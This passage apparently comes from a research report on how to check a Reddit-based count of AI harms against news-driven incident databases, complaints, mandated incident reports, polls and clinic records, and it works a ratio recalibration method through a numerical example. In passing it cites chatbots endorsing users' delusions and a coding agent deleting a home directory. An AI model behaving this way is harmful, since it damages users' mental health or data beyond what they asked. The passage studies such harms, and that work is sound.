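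Recalibrating a Reddit monitor against a database like this would be a serious mistake. Suppose the number of people harmed stays the same, but a Reddit thread leads to a newspaper feature, which leads to several database entries and more Reddit posts. Both counts jump in the same month, so the database appears to confirm the Reddit count. The spring 2025 thread about ChatGPT and delusions followed much of this path, since the OECD's entry on it cites the Reddit testimonies. If both series rise and fall with the news, re-fitting one to the other won't correct the error.

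The OECD monitor's reliance on news coverage is a defect, but it also makes the monitor useful as a measure of attention. Researchers could check whether Reddit posts about a given harm rise only when the monitor's weekly count of articles on that harm does.

### Complaints and reports required by law

Government agencies such as the US Federal Trade Commission collect consumer complaints. The FTC publishes counts of the complaints it receives but does not verify the complaints themselves. Like Reddit posts, these complaints depend on people noticing a harm and deciding to write about it. People also need to know which agency to write to, which they may learn from coverage of a scandal. People harmed by somebody else's use of AI may not know there was a product to complain about.

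Reports that companies must file depend less on public attention. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both laws target catastrophes. California's defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A chatbot reinforcing a user's delusion, or a coding agent deleting a home directory, falls far below that threshold. California is due to publish anonymised totals once a year from 2027, too rarely to correct a monthly estimate.

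The European Union's AI Act has a broader definition of a serious incident, which includes one person's death or serious harm to one person's health, so it could cover some of the cases in the Danish records. But the duty to report falls on the company, which first has to learn of the harm and conclude that its system probably played a part. The hospital may have the only record of both the illness and the chatbot use, and its notes are confidential. The reports also don't have to be made public, so researchers outside government may never get a series to compare with Reddit.

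California's Senate Bill 243, which Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe as the first US law to set safeguards for AI chatbots, will produce records closer to everyday use. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. These records are useful because the legal duty is fixed and the count is simple. However, the count will also rise when a company makes its detection of suicidal messages more sensitive, so a safer product could look more dangerous.

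### Polls as a check on sentiment

Opinion polls are the natural check on studies of how Reddit users feel about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), published in October, found that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each.

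If sentiment analysis also finds Reddit posts gloomy about AI, that agreement is a weak test of the monitor. A forum such as r/AIDangers would be gloomy whatever the public thought, and a monitor that always reported gloom would agree with all five surveys. A better test is whether Reddit sentiment and survey answers move together over time. This requires pollsters to repeat the same question, because switching from the pace of AI to its risks could change the answers more than a year of events would. The Our World in Data comparison is good evidence that the overall negative balance doesn't depend on one question, but the five surveys are worded too differently to show a trend.

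No one seems to have matched Reddit sentiment about AI with repeated polls. The best-known attempt on another subject gives reason for caution. O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2010), in *From Tweets to Polls*, found correlations as high as 0.80 between the sentiment of Twitter messages and polls in 2008 and 2009, including a relation between tweets containing the word "jobs" and consumer confidence. Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues (2021), in *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy*, found that this relation had disappeared after 2011. Better sorting of the tweets and newer sentiment tools did not restore it, and small choices, such as how many days to average over, could change the result a lot. Conrad and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence that the original match was more than chance.

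Polls also measure small changes poorly. With 1,000 respondents, a result of 64% has a margin of error of about three points, and the margin for the difference between two such polls is about four. A monthly poll would not detect a slow change in mood until it had gone on for some time.

Pollsters could check a count of harms more directly by asking people whether they had suffered a specific harm in the past year. If 5% of adults had lost money because of wrong advice from a chatbot, a random sample of 5,000 would include about 250 of them, and the estimate would be accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points. For a harm that affects one adult in 1,000, the same survey would find about five people, too few to distinguish a real increase from chance variation. Checking a count of rare and severe harms would require records from places where the affected people end up, such as clinics.

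### Recalibrating a monitor for one harm

Patients' records could become a reference series if clinics collected them in a more systematic way. Suppose researchers want to follow new episodes of psychosis in which a chatbot had endorsed the patient's false belief during the previous three months. They could proceed as follows:

1. A fixed group of clinics asks every new patient with psychosis the same questions about chatbots, and looks at chat logs if the patient agrees. It doesn't wait for patients or doctors to raise the subject.
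2. The clinics publish three numbers every month: how many patients they asked, how many had used a chatbot, and how many met the definition.
3. The researchers count Reddit posts that describe the same kind of episode, in forums they chose beforehand. They include posts by relatives, count each episode once, and correct the total with a fresh hand-labelled sample.
4. They calculate how many clinic cases there have been per post in recent months, and multiply this month's posts by that ratio. They revise the ratio whenever the clinics publish.
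5. They record each estimate before the clinic figure comes out, and compare its error with that of simply repeating the last clinic figure.

The fourth step can be written as

estimated cases = posts this month × (clinic cases in the last m months ÷ posts in the same months)

It is similar to ARGO but has one weight instead of 152, because there would be too few cases to estimate more. Vanderbilt's 28 cases in 40 months come to 0.7 a month, so it would take about 57 similar hospitals to supply 40 cases a month. Fewer might be enough if asking every patient uncovers cases that the notes left out. ILINet has about 4,000 clinics and practices, so a network of this size is plausible, though it would need funding.

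Suppose the clinics see 40 cases a month for six months while Reddit has 80 matching posts a month, a ratio of 0.5 cases per post. In the seventh month a news story doubles the posts to 160, so the estimate rises to 80 cases, but the clinics again report 40. If there are still 160 posts in the eighth month, the new estimate depends on how many months the researchers use to calculate the ratio.

| Months used | Cases per post | Estimate for month 8 | Margin of error from chance in the clinic counts |
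|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.43 | 69 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 53 | 22% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 40 | 31% |

A short window corrects the false alarm quickly but gives unsteady estimates in normal times. Repeating the last clinic figure would have given 40 in both months without any Reddit data. The posts would improve the estimate in a month when cases really doubled, because the monitor would then estimate 80 while repeating the last figure would still give 40. Researchers would have to run both methods for several years to learn whether real jumps are common enough to make up for the false ones.

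The clinics could normally tell the two kinds of jump apart from one month's count. If the true rate stayed at 40 cases a month, chance would rarely push the count above 52, and if the rate doubled to 80, chance would rarely bring the count below 62. Vanderbilt alone would expect about eight cases in a year at its old rate and 17 if the rate doubled, and chance could easily hide that difference.

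Such a check would miss the many affected people who never go to a clinic. If a news story persuaded families to seek help sooner, the clinic count would also rise with the Reddit count for a while. The share of new patients who had used a chatbot might be some evidence of this, but not proof. Clinic records would show that a chatbot endorsed a patient's belief, but not whether the patient would have stayed well without it. Finding out would require comparing these patients with similar people who didn't use a chatbot.

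The ratio would also apply only to this harm, in the countries where the clinics are. People are much more willing to post about a deleted home directory than about a psychotic episode, so a ratio of half a case per post for one can't be used to estimate cases of the other. Every other kind of harm on Reddit would need its own record, and nobody keeps one for most of them. The clinics would not ask about a harm that no one has described yet, so researchers would have to check the first posts about it one by one.
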